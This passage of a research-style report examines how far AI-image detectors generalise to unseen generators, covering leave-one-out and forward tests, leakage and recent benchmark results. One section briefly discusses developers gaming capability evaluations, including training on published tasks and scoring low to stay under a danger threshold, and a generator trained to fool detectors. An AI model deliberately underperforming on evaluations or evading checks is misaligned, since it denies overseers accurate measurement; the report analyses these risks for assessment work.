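*On multidimensional record patterns* (2019) adds that records at different positions are independent, so we can calculate how unusual a given number of records is. Ten exchangeable models set six or more records only about 2% of the time, and all ten set records in about one in 3.6 million trials. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) uses the same test on financial returns and finds too many record gains for the returns to be independent.

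A developer's new flagship model nearly always sets a record. On the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 and its successor o3 scored 147.1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0.

The result of the test depends heavily on which models we plot. Epoch AI's table of frontier models lists only those that were state of the art, so every model in it set a record by construction, and counting those records tells us nothing. Kim and colleagues mention a leaderboard with over 2,000 models. Even if those models were exchangeable, about eight would set records, and a chart of only those eight would show each model beating the one before. Conversely, a list padded with small, cheap models that were never meant to be the best would contain few records even if the frontier kept advancing.

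A fair count needs a rule that fixes the list of models without using their scores, such as including every model that a given developer announces as its flagship. Developers choose each flagship partly because it beats the previous one, but this doesn't make the sample unfair, because they will choose the future flagships that the tester wants to predict in the same way.

The spacing of the records also suggests that the models aren't exchangeable. In a long exchangeable list, the second half should contain only about 0.7 records on average. For records to keep coming at a steady pace, the total number of models would have to nearly triple between one record and the next. But Epoch AI found that the top score rose steadily, by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Because the pace changed, subtracting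 one constant trend from the scores wouldn't make the models exchangeable either.

### When developers respond to the tests

Generators and models would change even without testing, but some changes are responses to the tests. *RealGen* (2025) trained an image generator using detectors as the reward, so that it learned to make images the detectors accept as real. A user can also exploit a detector's weaknesses with existing generators. If a detector fails on 8% of the available generators, someone who tries ten at random has a 57% chance of finding at least one that it fails on.

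Capability tests can influence developers too. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that METR's tasks come largely from a set with published descriptions, so a developer could train on similar tasks, such as cybersecurity contests, to raise its model's score. A developer that wanted to stay below a danger threshold would have an incentive to score low.

There is little evidence so far that published tasks distort METR's results. In March, METR (2026) compared its estimates with and without the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, and the estimates for most models were about the same. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was 40% shorter without the public tasks. METR attributes this to high scores on one public set, RE-Bench, and thinks those scores are legitimate. However, the comparison would miss training on similar tasks if it raised scores on the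 private tasks too.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) notes that suite builders also react to models, often by selecting questions that the best current ones get wrong, as the builders of Humanity's Last Exam did. This puts the models used for the selection at a disadvantage compared with later ones. It breaks exchangeability much as training a detector on the generators used to test it does, except that here the bias favors the later models.

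No one can calculate the size of these reactions in advance, because it depends on what people decide to do. Keeping tasks and detectors private makes it harder for people to react, but also harder for outsiders to check the results.

### Narrower claims that sampling could support

A defender of sampling can reply that exchangeability may still hold within one family or over a few months. Barber and colleagues partly support this. Their bound requires only that swapping the new item with a past one would make little difference, which can be true of neighbouring releases even when the series as a whole clearly drifts. Epstein and colleagues limit their claim about future generators to those that are "architecturally similar" to earlier ones, and Pellegrini and colleagues saw the most noticeable drops in detection when new architectures arrived.

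A narrower claim usually has less data behind it. If a detector passed on all four versions of Midjourney in the suite of Epstein and colleagues, the zero-failure bound for the next version would be 53%, even if the versions were independent draws from one population. Adaptations of Stable Diffusion are a better case because there are thousands of them, and many developers make them in parallel, so their order probably matters little. If a detector passed on 299 adaptations drawn at random from a site such as Hugging Face, the bound for another drawn the same way would be 1%. This may be the best claim sampling can currently support for image detectors, but it covers only new variants of a well-known generator.

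To show that a family or period is exchangeable, a tester would have to define it before seeing any results, using something others can check, such as a shared base model. The tester would then list every release that fits the definition, leave the detector unchanged, and look for a trend in its results. The record test, which counts how often a new generator is the hardest so far, can help here, but it is weak for short series, since even five such records among ten generators would not be very surprising. Barber and colleagues also mention sequential tests of exchangeability, which follow a stream of results and can be used to build methods for detecting a change.

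Passing these tests would be evidence about the releases so far, but the next release could still belong to a new family. The tester may not be able to tell whether it does before it comes out, or even afterwards if it is a closed product such as Midjourney.

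## What does a leave-one-out test show?

Because nobody can test a detector on an unreleased generator, a tester can treat an existing generator as if it were unreleased. The tester trains the detector on images from other generators, then measures how well it detects images from the one left out. Most claims about "unseen generators" rely on a test like this. The result depends heavily on which generators the tester holds out and which stay in training.

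### Four ways to hold generators out

The simplest design is to train a detector on one generator and test it on many others. Repeating this for every generator gives a square table of scores, which shows how well the traces learned from one generator help detect another's output. Often they help little. In the table for video generators in *Preserving Forgery Artifacts* (2026), transfer tended to be better between generators with similar architectures. *SciFigDetect* (2026) covers scientific figures from two generators, GPT and Nano Banana. A detector called Effort, trained only on Nano Banana's figures, got 97.57% of those right but only 28.40% of GPT's. This design is harsh because a real developer would train on every generator available.

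The leave-one-out test is closer to what developers do. With twelve generators, the tester trains a detector on eleven, tests it on the twelfth, and repeats this until each generator has been left out once. The twelve scores therefore come from twelve different detectors. The developer will release another detector, trained on all twelve generators, so the test measures the training recipe rather than the released detector. If the generators were independent draws from one population, the average score would be an unbiased estimate of how the recipe, given eleven generators, does on a new one. *PulseGuard* (2026) reports such a test for a detector that looks for signs of a pulse in talking-face videos. The mean AUROC over seven generators was 0.754, about 0.07 lower than when all seven were in training.

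A stricter version leaves out a whole family of generators at once, to test whether the detector can handle a kind it wasn't trained on. Scores usually fall as more generators are withheld. *UniGADD* (2026) withheld between 3 and 13 generators, picking ten random subsets for each number. When the number rose from 3 to 13, its own detector's accuracy on the withheld generators fell by about 15 percentage points, and an older detector's fell by about 31. Removing generators at random is not the same as removing a family, but removing more of them makes it less likely that a close relative remains in the training set. *VIGIL* (2026) trains its detector on only three generators, then tests it at five levels explicitly ordered by distance from the training data. The levels start with new faces from the same three generators, then move to unseen generators of related types and later to different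 tasks.

The fourth design is the forward test, which follows the order in which generators were released. Epstein and colleagues introduced it for images, and Pellegrini and colleagues standardized it in AI-GenBench. They sort 36 generators by release date into nine windows of four. Each generator supplies 4,000 images for training and 1,000 for testing, matched by an equal number of real images. The detector is trained on the first window and tested on the second. The second window is then added to the training set, training continues from where it stopped, and the detector is tested on the third. This repeats until the detector has been trained on eight windows and tested on the ninth. The main result is the average of the eight "Next Period" scores.

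AI-GenBench also has a "Whole Period" score, which combines the next window with all the earlier ones. This score is poor evidence about new generators, because by the last test the detector has already trained on eight of the nine windows.

The windows hold equal numbers of generators but cover different lengths of time. All four generators in the sixth window came out in November and December 2021, right after those in the fifth. FLUX.1, in the ninth, came out 16 months after the newest generator in the training set. The "next period" can therefore mean next month or next year. The dates can also be uncertain. Epstein and colleagues could not tell which version of Midjourney its public interface was running on a given day, so they dated its images by when they collected them.

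### An invented example

Suppose twelve generators belong to three families of four, A, B and C, released in that order with no overlap. A detector catches 95% of the fakes from a generator it hasn't trained on if it has trained on another member of the same family. If it has trained only on other families, it catches 70% when at least one of them is newer than the test generator and 50% when all are older. These numbers are made up, but they are enough to calculate the detection rate each design would produce.

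| Design | Average share of fakes caught | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Train on one, test on the other eleven | 62% to 77%, depending on the one | How far one generator's traces carry |
| Leave one generator out | 95% | A new member of a known family |
| Leave one family out | 63% | A new family, partly with hindsight |
| Forward test, one generator at a time | 87% | The next release, if new families keep arriving at the same rate |
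| Forward test, four at a time | 50% | A whole new family, before any retraining |

Leaving out one generator gives 95% every time because three others from its family always stay in training. Leaving out a whole family removes them, but when the tester leaves out A or B, the detector still learns from C, which did not exist when A and B appeared. Only the 50% result for C reflects a situation a developer could really have faced.

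The two forward tests differ only in step size. When the step is one generator, nine of the eleven tests involve a family already represented in the detector's training data, and two involve the first member of a new family. When the step is four generators, every test involves a new family. A tester could truthfully report either 87% or 50% as the detector's performance on future generators.

Among real generators, family doesn't reliably predict how well a detector will transfer. *R²BD* (2026) found that detectors trained on one generator often did much worse on others of the same family. In *Present and Future Generalization of Synthetic Image Detectors* (2024), a generator's age mattered more than its family, and a detector trained on Stable Diffusion XL did worse than average on the older Stable Diffusion 1 models. So training on a newer generator doesn't always help with older ones,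 and leaving out a family by name may not remove the generators that matter most.

### How held-out scores come out too high

The most common leak in a leave-one-out test occurs when a method closely related to the one left out stays in the training data. *DeepFake Doctor* (Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach, 2025) examined the leave-one-out test that researchers usually ran on FakeAVCeleb, a collection of videos with a fake face, a fake voice or both. The test counted videos made with Wav2Lip, a tool that alters lip movements, as two separate methods depending on whether the sound was real. When researchers left one out, the other stayed in the training data, so the detector had already trained on the visual manipulation it was tested on. The paper redefined a method as one video technique, whatever the sound, and added tests that leave out a whole family, such as every video with altered lips.

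Sometimes the test images themselves leak into training. *When Are Predictions Enough?* (2026) studies ways to combine the outputs of 21 existing deepfake detectors, and excludes eight generators from the data used to train the combination. It warns that many of the test images from those eight generators also appear in the collection on which some of the 21 detectors were trained.

Pretrained networks raise a similar doubt. AI-GenBench forbids extra training on the detection task but allows detectors to start from general-purpose networks such as CLIP and DINOv2. These networks are newer than many of the benchmark's generators, so the detectors it tests on the early windows could not have existed at the time. The networks may also have learned from web images that include the test generators' output.

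Tuning is a subtler leak, because a developer who picks settings by their score on the held-out generator lets that generator shape the detector. In *EMO-BOOST*, Marik, Klemt and Rohrbach (2026) added emotion cues to an existing detector, SIMBA. Their ordinary validation data contained no unseen methods, so they tuned on 20% of each held-out test set and then included those videos in the final score. The average AUROC on FakeAVCeleb rose from 0.932 to 0.953, but this test can't show how much, if any, of that gain is real.

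Comparing many designs on one benchmark also tends to make the best scorer look better than it is. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues, 2025) used Next Period scores on AI-GenBench to compare design choices, such as training length and ways of altering training images, then combined the best choices and scored the combination on the same benchmark. Suppose ten settings are equally good and their scores vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring one will look about 1.5 points better than it is, on average. Developers can avoid this by tuning on the later generators within the training set and using the real test only once. They can also fix the threshold in advance, as Thakur and colleagues did.

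A detector can also succeed for reasons unrelated to generators. If all the real photographs in a collection are compressed and the fakes are not, the detector can learn to recognise compression, which will work on any generator the tester leaves out. The GenImage suite has a compression bias, which *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) reduces by applying the same light JPEG compression to every generated image.

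Klemt and colleagues measured how much such a shortcut can affect scores. In FakeAVCeleb, videos with fake sound tend to begin with a brief silence. One version of SIMBA had an AUROC of 0.9998 on a held-out group of videos with real pictures and fake sound. When the researchers cut the silence, the AUROC fell to 0.54. Starting the training clips at random points nearly removed the effect, though that version scored lower, at 0.94, before the silence was cut. Leaving out one method after another would never have exposed this problem, because the silence was in the training data every time.

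Subject matter can mislead in the same way. Amanzadi, Dehghanian and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Generalization in Visual Domains*, retrained a detector called SSP on Stable Diffusion images. It correctly classified 93% of images from GenImage but only 60% of those from Chameleon, a collection of very realistic pictures. They argue that a test should combine new generators with new subjects. Their own training set doesn't quite allow this, since it includes images from two of their three established test collections and images made from prompts based on the third. Changing everything at once also makes a lower score harder to explain. As *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) points out, moving from a GAN collection to a diffusion collection changes the real photographs as well as the generators, so either could cause the drop.

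### Averages and error bars

*PulseGuard*'s mean of 0.754 averages scores that range from 0.567, barely better than guessing, to 0.863. A generator that is easy to detect when included in training can be hard to detect when left out. Of the seven generators, Real3DPortrait had the highest AUROC when included in training, 0.937, but only 0.730 when held out. In *Decay-Region Group Delay as a Forensic Cue for AI-Generated Impulsive Sounds* (2026), one detector of fake sounds scored 0.918 on one held-out generator and 0.457 on another.

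An average also depends on what the tester counts as one method. On a newer video collection, DeepSpeak v2, Marik and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.953 for SIMBA over 18 held-out sets, of which 15 are single methods and three are families. Twelve of the 15 combine the same three video techniques with different sound, and SIMBA scores above 0.996 on all twelve. If each of the six video techniques counts once, the average over single methods falls from 0.974 to 0.937. SIMBA scores lowest on FaceFusion, a face-swapping tool, at 0.69. The face-swapping family seems to contain only FaceFusion, yet SIMBA scores 0.63 on the family, so a single held-out result can presumably shift by several points between training runs.

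Published error bars usually leave out the largest source of error, which is the choice of generators in the suite. *PulseGuard* gives a margin for each generator, mostly about 0.01, from five training runs with different random seeds. The standard deviation between its seven generators' scores is 0.11. If the seven scores were independent, a 95% interval for the mean would run from about 0.65 to 0.86. Pellegrini and colleagues' comparison of design choices reports the spread over three training runs and intervals from resampling the test images 10,000 times, but neither reflects the choice of generators.

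Even the interval from 0.65 to 0.86 is probably too narrow, because the scores aren't independent. With seven generators, any two training sets share five of their six generators. If the detector learns to rely on a misleading feature of those shared generators, all the scores fall together, and the spread between them doesn't reflect the error. Training sets also overlap in a forward test, where each one contains all the earlier ones. Testers can at least resample related items as a unit, as *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* does with each photograph and all the synthetic versions made from it. The same method would work for families of generators, but a suite with three families has too few to resample.

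### What malware researchers learned about time

Computer security researchers faced these problems earlier. Malware, like generators, comes in families, and new families keep appearing. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) re-tested two well-known classifiers of Android malware, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. Researchers had usually split apps at random into training and test sets. A random split is likely to put at least one member of every malware family in the training set, but in real use some families are new.

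Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- In each test period, the malware and the harmless apps must come from the same dates. Otherwise a classifier can tell them apart by the version of Android they were written for.
- The share of malware in the test must match the share in the wild, which they put at about 10% for Android.

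They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of malware that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. It is 1 at best. With 10% malware throughout, the results were:

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split into ten parts | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on later apps, test on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

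In the second row, the training and test apps also came from different periods, but the classifiers did better on apps older than their training data than on newer ones. Pendlebury and colleagues explain that a classifier that has seen one variant of an old family will probably recognise the others.

The third condition mattered as much as the first. When 90% of the apps in both training and testing were malware, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 on the random split and 0.96 on the forward test, so the unrealistic mix hid almost all of the decline. Half the images in AI-GenBench are fake, so its accuracy figures won't carry over to a platform where most images are real, although AUROC and the miss rate don't depend on the mix.

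The choice of test changed which classifier looked best. On the random split, a third classifier based on deep learning did about as well as DREBIN. Over the two years of the forward test, the deep learning classifier's F1 score averaged 0.64, against 0.58 for DREBIN. Retraining DREBIN every month on all the newly labelled apps raised its average to 0.82. AI-GenBench assumes regular retraining, so its results apply only to developers who retrain regularly.

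### Secret attacks in speech tests

Researchers who detect fake speech have kept some attacks back for the final test since at least 2015. In the ASVspoof challenges, teams build detectors to protect systems that recognise people by voice. *Spoofing detection under noisy conditions* (2016) describes the 2015 design, in which five of the ten attacks appeared only in the evaluation set. *ASVspoof 2019* (Todisco, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the 2019 challenge, in which teams trained their detectors on fake speech from six systems and were evaluated on fake speech from two of those and eleven others.

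Todisco and colleagues report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common. The best of 48 teams reached 0.22% and the next 1.86%, while many were between 5% and 10%. The hardest attack to detect was the least effective at fooling the voice-recognition system, so attacks that are harder to detect aren't always more dangerous.

The 2019 teams could tune their detectors only on known attacks. *A Training-Efficient Transformer-Based Anti-Spoofing Network for Logical Access in ASVspoof 5* (2026) describes a later edition with eight attacks for training, eight different ones for tuning and 16 more for the evaluation. Teams can therefore tune their detectors on unfamiliar attacks without using the evaluation attacks. The organisers also made the attacks harder. Contributors tested them against stand-in detectors, and the challenge included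 adversarial attacks for the first time, according to Wang, Delgado and colleagues in *ASVspoof 5* (2024). A separate collection, *SpoofCeleb* (2024), grades some of its attacks by how much of the system is new. For example, an attack may use a known architecture with different settings, or only one of its two main components may be familiar.

Keeping the test attacks secret prevents teams from tuning on them more reliably than trusting them not to. But the attacks were unknown only to the teams, because the organisers had to build the evaluation from existing systems. The equal error rate also depends on a threshold that the organisers find using the correct labels, which a bank protecting its phone line couldn't do.

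### One failure counts for more than many passes

One clear failure refutes the claim that a detector works on any generator. Effort, trained on Nano Banana alone, scored 28.40% on GPT's figures, which is enough to show that it doesn't recognise AI-generated figures in general. Before drawing that conclusion, the tester should check that the failure doesn't come from a difference in format or a badly placed threshold. The result applies only to that detector with that training, so a different detector or training method might still succeed.

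Passing a leave-one-out test supports only a claim about generators that differ from the training set about as much as the one left out. If a detector works on a left-out version of Midjourney when three other versions are in the training set, it will probably work on another small update. Success on a left-out family of generators is better evidence because the difference is larger, but it is still only one case. The same limit applies when researchers leave out one language model and predict its benchmark scores from the others.

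A held-out score is therefore hard to interpret unless you know which generator in the training data was most closely related to the test generator, and how much older it was. A newsroom that has those two facts and knows how a new generator works can judge whether the test covered a similar case.

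## How have image detectors done on generators released after them?

Detectors have a mixed record on later generators. A detector that researchers keep retraining usually gives the next generator's images higher fake scores than real photographs, but at a fixed threshold it can still miss many of them. Published detectors that nobody has updated do much worse, and most of them classify nearly every image from 2025 and 2026 as real. Two detectors from 2026 have performed well on newer generators, so this decline isn't inevitable. The studies differ in their training images, real photographs and image processing, so their results don't isolate the effect of new generators.

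### Forward tests on generators up to 2024

The forward test by Epstein and colleagues at the software company Adobe used 570,221 synthetic images from 14 generators released between June 2020 and March 2023. The real images came from LAION-400M, a large collection of web images, and the detector was a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. Once a generator was in the training set, the detector rated all of its images as more likely to be fake than the real ones, and labeled at least 96% of them fake. Training on later generators didn't make it worse at detecting images from earlier ones.

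The detector was trained on generators in order of release, which gave 13 tests on a generator it had not yet trained on. In at least nine of them the AUROC was 0.98 or more, including the tests on four versions of Midjourney and two of Stable Diffusion. The share of fakes caught varied much more. The most extreme case was GLIDE, where the detector caught 15% of fakes despite a perfect AUROC. Adobe's generator, Firefly, came last in the series, and the detector caught relatively few of its images even after training on the other 13. Epstein and colleagues took this as a sign that Firefly differs significantly from earlier generators, and their claim about future generators covers only those with similar architectures.

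A detector can do worse even on a close successor to the generator it was trained on. Epstein and colleagues also built a detector that marks which parts of a photograph a generator has filled in. They trained it on edits by Stable Diffusion 1 and tested it on edits by Stable Diffusion 2, whose editing model came out a month later. It found 72% of the generated pixels, compared with 97% for a detector trained on Stable Diffusion 2 itself.

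Pellegrini and colleagues compared 12 simple detectors, all built on general-purpose pretrained networks, in their own forward test, with 36 generators in windows of four. A fully retrained DINOv2 had the highest AUROC on the next window, averaging 0.942, with an average accuracy of 84.1%. Half the test images are fake, so if all its errors were missed fakes, it missed about 32% of the fakes. A detector built on CLIP had a slightly lower AUROC (0.920) but a higher accuracy (85.3%).

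These averages don't show two drops in performance, a smaller one in the sixth window, which includes GLIDE and Latent Diffusion, and a larger one in the eighth, which contains Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 and DeepFloyd IF, another diffusion model. The larger drop is surprising because Stable Diffusion was developed directly from Latent Diffusion, which was already in the training set. Epstein and colleagues' detector had ranked Stable Diffusion images almost perfectly at the same stage.

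One likely reason is that Pellegrini and colleagues compress, blur and resize their test images to imitate pictures on social media, while Epstein and colleagues tested clean crops. DeepFloyd IF may also have lowered the window's average, since it works directly on pixels rather than on a compressed representation. Including a predecessor in the training set didn't prevent the drop.

### Published detectors on newer generators

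Most people who use a detector can't retrain it every few months, so they download one and run it as it is. In *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well detectors work when used this way. They ran 23 versions of 16 published detectors, without any adjustment, on 12 datasets covering 291 generators, and classified an image as fake if it scored above 0.5.

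The best detector, Community Forensics, had an average accuracy of 75%, and the worst had 37.5%. A detector's rank on one dataset only moderately predicted its rank on another. The median correlation between rankings on two datasets was 0.52, and for one pair it was 0.01.

Average accuracy across all detectors fell from about 79% on generators from 2020 and 2021 to about 38% on those from 2024. It was 87% for ProGAN, but 24% for Midjourney v7, 21% for Flux Dev and 18% for Firefly v4. Even Community Forensics reached only 35% to 42% on the newest commercial generators. The figures for single generators presumably count only fakes, so 21% means the average detector caught about a fifth of the images from Flux Dev. Random guessing would catch half of them but also flag half of all real photographs.

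The decline by year isn't a clean forward test, because the detectors date from 2020 to 2025 and many of them trained on the older generators in the test. Part of the fall from 79% to 38% therefore reflects the loss of an unfair advantage. Four of the authors have addresses at Scam.ai, a company that sells deepfake detection and may benefit if free detectors look weak. The paper also contains careless errors, giving the best detector's average as 75% in the text and 78% in a table and crediting several detectors to the wrong people. These errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points between old and new generators, but the individual figures deserve some caution.

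*AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence because all its generators are recent, with 14 from 2025 and 12 from 2026. The suite has 126,600 synthetic images and as many real ones, matched by topic. Ding and colleagues tested 15 published detectors on it and found accuracies between 38.8% and 55.4%, where guessing gives 50%.

Twelve of the 15 detectors caught fewer than 12% of the fakes, and two of those, AIDE and BSF, caught about one in a thousand. The other three caught between 33% and 51%, but they also flagged between 22% and 61% of the real images as fake.

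A better threshold wouldn't make these detectors accurate, because the scores they gave real and fake images overlapped almost completely. Ding and colleagues also report average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real images. To calculate it, one goes down the list of images from most to least suspicious, notes at each fake what share of the images so far are fakes, and averages those shares. If half the images are fake, guessing gives about 50%, and the best of the 15 detectors reached 59.2%.

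### What retraining fixed

The same detector designs did far better after Ding and colleagues retrained them on 12,660 images from the suite, with only about 240 fakes per generator. Wang and colleagues' 2019 detector rose from 52.8% to 84.8%, and AIDE rose from 49.7% to 87.1%. MAFDNet, a new detector by Ding and colleagues, reached 88.5%. The new images therefore still contain traces that even the 2019 design can learn to detect. But these results don't measure performance on unseen generators, because all 26 generators were in the training set.

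MAFDNet then scored 69.8% on one outside dataset, DailyBench, and 68.3% on another, Treasure-37. Something other than new generators must account for much of this fall of almost 20 points. Judging by their names, three of DailyBench's seven generators and 11 of Treasure-37's 37 were in MAFDNet's training set. MAFDNet also scored 74.0% on FLUX.1 and 81.6% on Qwen-Image-2512, two DailyBench generators that were not in its training set, and both scores are above its average for the whole dataset.

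### Two detectors that held up better

FOX, the detector in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, has the best published record on generators from 2025 and 2026. Its developers briefly fine-tuned DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network, on real and synthetic images. Gemini 2.0 Flash generated 98.4% of the 360,000 synthetic training images. On 33 other generators, FOX had a mean AUROC of 0.961 and a mean accuracy of 89.8% at a threshold of 0.5. On the 14 of those released after December 2024, its mean AUROC was 0.934.

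The 14 generators are "later" than December 2024, when the Chameleon collection became public. The developers used Chameleon to decide which version of FOX to keep. But some of the training images came from GPT-Image-1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, so at least one of the 14 generators, Lumina-Image 2.0 from February 2025, is older than part of the training data. Others are clearly newer, such as GPT-Image-2, on which FOX had an AUROC of 0.907.

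The mean of 0.934 also includes one almost complete failure. On FLUX.2 Klein, from January 2026, FOX had an AUROC of 0.536, barely better than guessing, although it had scored 0.999 on FLUX.1, an earlier generator from the same company. Its mean on the other 13 generators was about 0.965. If FLUX.2 Klein were the only failure and the 14 generators were independent draws, the 95% upper bound on FOX's chance of failing on the next generator would be about 30%.

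*SSAFE* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an even simpler detector, a single linear formula fitted to the output of an unchanged pretrained network, PE-Core. The training set had 10,000 images, with fakes from eight generators, the newest of which was Stable Diffusion 3.5. The detector caught 94.4% of the fakes and recognised 98.3% of the real photographs in RealWorldBench, a new suite with 28 generators and recent photographs from phones and stock-photo sites.

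At least four of the 28 generators were also in the training set, but leaving them out lowers the average catch rate only to 93.6%. For generators from 2025, the detector caught 98.7% of the fakes from Google's Nano Banana and 94.2% from GPT-Image-1, but only 77.9% from Seedream 3 and 74.8% from Halfmoon.

Lee and colleagues also trained the same kind of detector on images from GANs and diffusion models and tested it on ten newer generators. Several of these, such as LlamaGen and VAR, are autoregressive, meaning that they build an image through a sequence of predictions instead of by removing noise. The detector was right 99.9% of the time. Some older detector designs also did well, so the test may simply be easy, but the result shows that a new generator architecture doesn't always make a detector less accurate.

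Both favourable results come from researchers testing their own detectors. Ding and colleagues also tested their own detector, MAFDNet, and they retrained the competing detectors without tuning those detectors' settings. Independent tests of FOX and the SSAFE detector on the AIGI-26 images would show whether the good or the bad results are more typical of current detectors.

### How old and how varied the training images were

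The detectors that failed on AIGI-26 had mostly been trained on much older images. Ding and colleagues mention a standard training set of 144,000 images from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4, which date from 2017 and 2022. That leaves a gap of three years or more between the training images and a generator from 2025 or 2026. FOX was trained mainly on images from a 2025 generator, so its gap was about a year at most. In the forward tests, the next generator often came out within months.

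Ren and colleagues report results for several versions of the detector AIDE that differ only in their training images. On a dataset of images from 46 generators, the version trained on GenImage, which covers eight generators, scored 54%, and the version trained only on ProGAN images scored 5%.

Training on newer images usually improves detectors, but not all of them. FOX's developers retrained three older detectors on FOX's training data and tested them on a mix of 14 older and newer generators. Mean AUROC rose from 0.638 to 0.879 for RINE, rose only slightly for SPAI, from 0.812 to 0.829, and fell from 0.933 to 0.914 for B-Free. On the 14 generators released after December 2024, four retrained rivals scored between 0.825 and 0.888 while FOX scored 0.934, so FOX's design also contributed to its performance.

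The variety of generators in the training data seems to matter less than one might expect, at least for detectors that start from a strong pretrained network. FOX did well after training almost entirely on one generator. Lee and colleagues compared training sets on RealWorldBench. Average accuracy was 96.0% with 28 generators and 50,000 images, and 96.4% with 10,000 images from eight generators chosen to be as different from one another as possible. With eight generators picked at random, it was 94.9%.

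The studies also disagree about which pretrained network to use. Lee and colleagues found that real and synthetic images form separate clusters in the output of PE-Core but overlap in that of DINOv3. FOX's developers found DINOv3 the best of eight networks, with a mean AUROC of 0.988 on five older generators against 0.881 for CLIP, but they didn't test PE-Core. They also trained a small classifier on each network's output, whereas Lee and colleagues looked at how images group together before any training on the detection task. A classifier may still be able to tell real images from synthetic ones when the two overlap in a network's raw output.

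### Which photographs counted as real

A detector can also fail because the real photographs are unfamiliar. Lee and colleagues trained their detector on four different sets and tested each version on RealWorldBench:

| Training set | Generators in it | Fakes caught | Real photographs recognised | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGIBench, 288,000 images | 2 | 78.4% | 65.6% | 0.815 |
| OpenFake, 50,000 images | 35 | 94.9% | 29.7% | 0.875 |
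| Combined set, 50,000 images | 28 | 95.3% | 96.8% | 0.995 |
| Selected set, 10,000 images | 8 | 94.4% | 98.3% | 0.990 |

The version trained on OpenFake caught almost as many fakes as the best version, but it misclassified 70% of the real photographs as fake. On OpenFake's own photographs, detectors trained the same way had classified more than 99% as real. The combined and selected sets include recent high-resolution photographs, some from the stock-photo sites Pexels and Pixabay. RealWorldBench takes some of its real photographs from the same two sites, so the results in the last two rows are probably better than they would be with photographs from elsewhere.

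The retrained detectors in AIGI-26 show the same problem. One of them, LTD, recognised 76% of the real images in AIGI-26 but only 10% of those in DailyBench, while it caught more than 90% of the fakes in both. Nearly all of LTD's errors on DailyBench were false alarms, so its average accuracy of 52% there does not mean that it failed to recognise new fakes.

Detectors usually err by classifying new fakes as real photographs, but they can also classify real photographs as fake. The usual pattern depends on real photographs staying much the same, and cameras, phones and editing software change too. A detector trained on an old collection of photographs may therefore treat a sharp new one as suspicious. FOX's real images came from five established collections, including ImageNet and COCO, so its results provide little evidence about false alarms on recent phone pictures.

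### Thresholds and image processing

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice between AUROC and accuracy. FOX has an AUROC of 0.900 on Firefly, but its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is 58.7%. If it recognised nearly all the real photographs, it detected about 17% of the Firefly images. These images come from an early version of Firefly and are older than FOX's training data, so a detector can combine a high AUROC with low accuracy on older generators too.

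Across 1,808 experiments, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between AUROC and accuracy. The two measures usually agree, but in some cases AUROC is above 0.8 while accuracy is below 50%. Studies that report only AUROC therefore tend to make detectors look better. This difference between the measures can explain how a detector that Pellegrini and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.942 but an accuracy of 84.1%. It can't explain the results of the published detectors on AIGI-26, which also did poorly at ranking fake images above real ones.

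Image processing can have as large an effect as a new generator. Pellegrini and colleagues compared shrinking a large image with taking five full-resolution crops, two ways to fit it into a network that accepts only small images. Shrinking can erase fine traces of generation, but one detector built on CLIP was 85.3% accurate on the next window with shrunken images and 76.8% with crops. Another detector built on CLIP lost about 13 points of accuracy from cropping. The other four lost less, and one with DINOv2 had almost the same AUROC either way.

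Blur lowered accuracy more. Ding and colleagues found that, on generators MAFDNet had trained on, a blur with a standard deviation of one pixel reduced its accuracy from about 88% to 60%, and a standard deviation of two pixels reduced it to close to chance. Before the main test, they saved every image in the same high-quality JPEG format so that no detector could succeed by recognising file formats.

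None of these six studies changes only the generator. Thakur and colleagues came closer to isolating its effect with their test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and their best detector still missed 43% of the new fakes. So a new generator can be enough to make a detector fail, even if photographs and processing explain part of the failures in the larger studies.

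## Can a detector's reach be justified without sampling?

A coverage claim can also rest on a reason why future fakes must differ from photographs. Generators might share a component that leaves a trace, all photographs might have some property that fakes lack, or the makers of generators might deliberately mark their output. If the reason is sound, a developer doesn't need a sample of 59 generators to support the claim, but does need to know whether the reason applies to the next generator.

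### A shared part and its trace

Most image generators work on a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in steps to the size of the finished picture, which is called upsampling. One common method inserts a zero between neighbouring values, then applies a filter that replaces each zero with a weighted sum of the values on either side. A row of 1, 1, 1 first becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. If both weights are 0.5, each zero becomes 1 and the row is flat again. But generators learn their filters in training, and the weights need not add up to exactly 1. With weights of 0.5 and 0.4, the row becomes 1, 0.9, 1, 0.9, 1, a ripple that repeats every two pixels. In real generators the ripple is usually too faint to see, but because it repeats at a fixed distance, it appears as a peak when software splits the image into its spatial frequencies.

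Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion use a decoder to turn a compressed representation into pixels. People who adapt Stable Diffusion to a new style usually retrain the part that removes noise and leave the decoder unchanged. A detector of the decoder's trace should therefore work on thousands of adaptations, including future ones. Its developer can train it without any generated pictures, by running photographs through the matching encoder and back through the decoder. Each copy has the same content as the original plus the decoder's trace, so the detector can't rely on subject matter to tell them apart.

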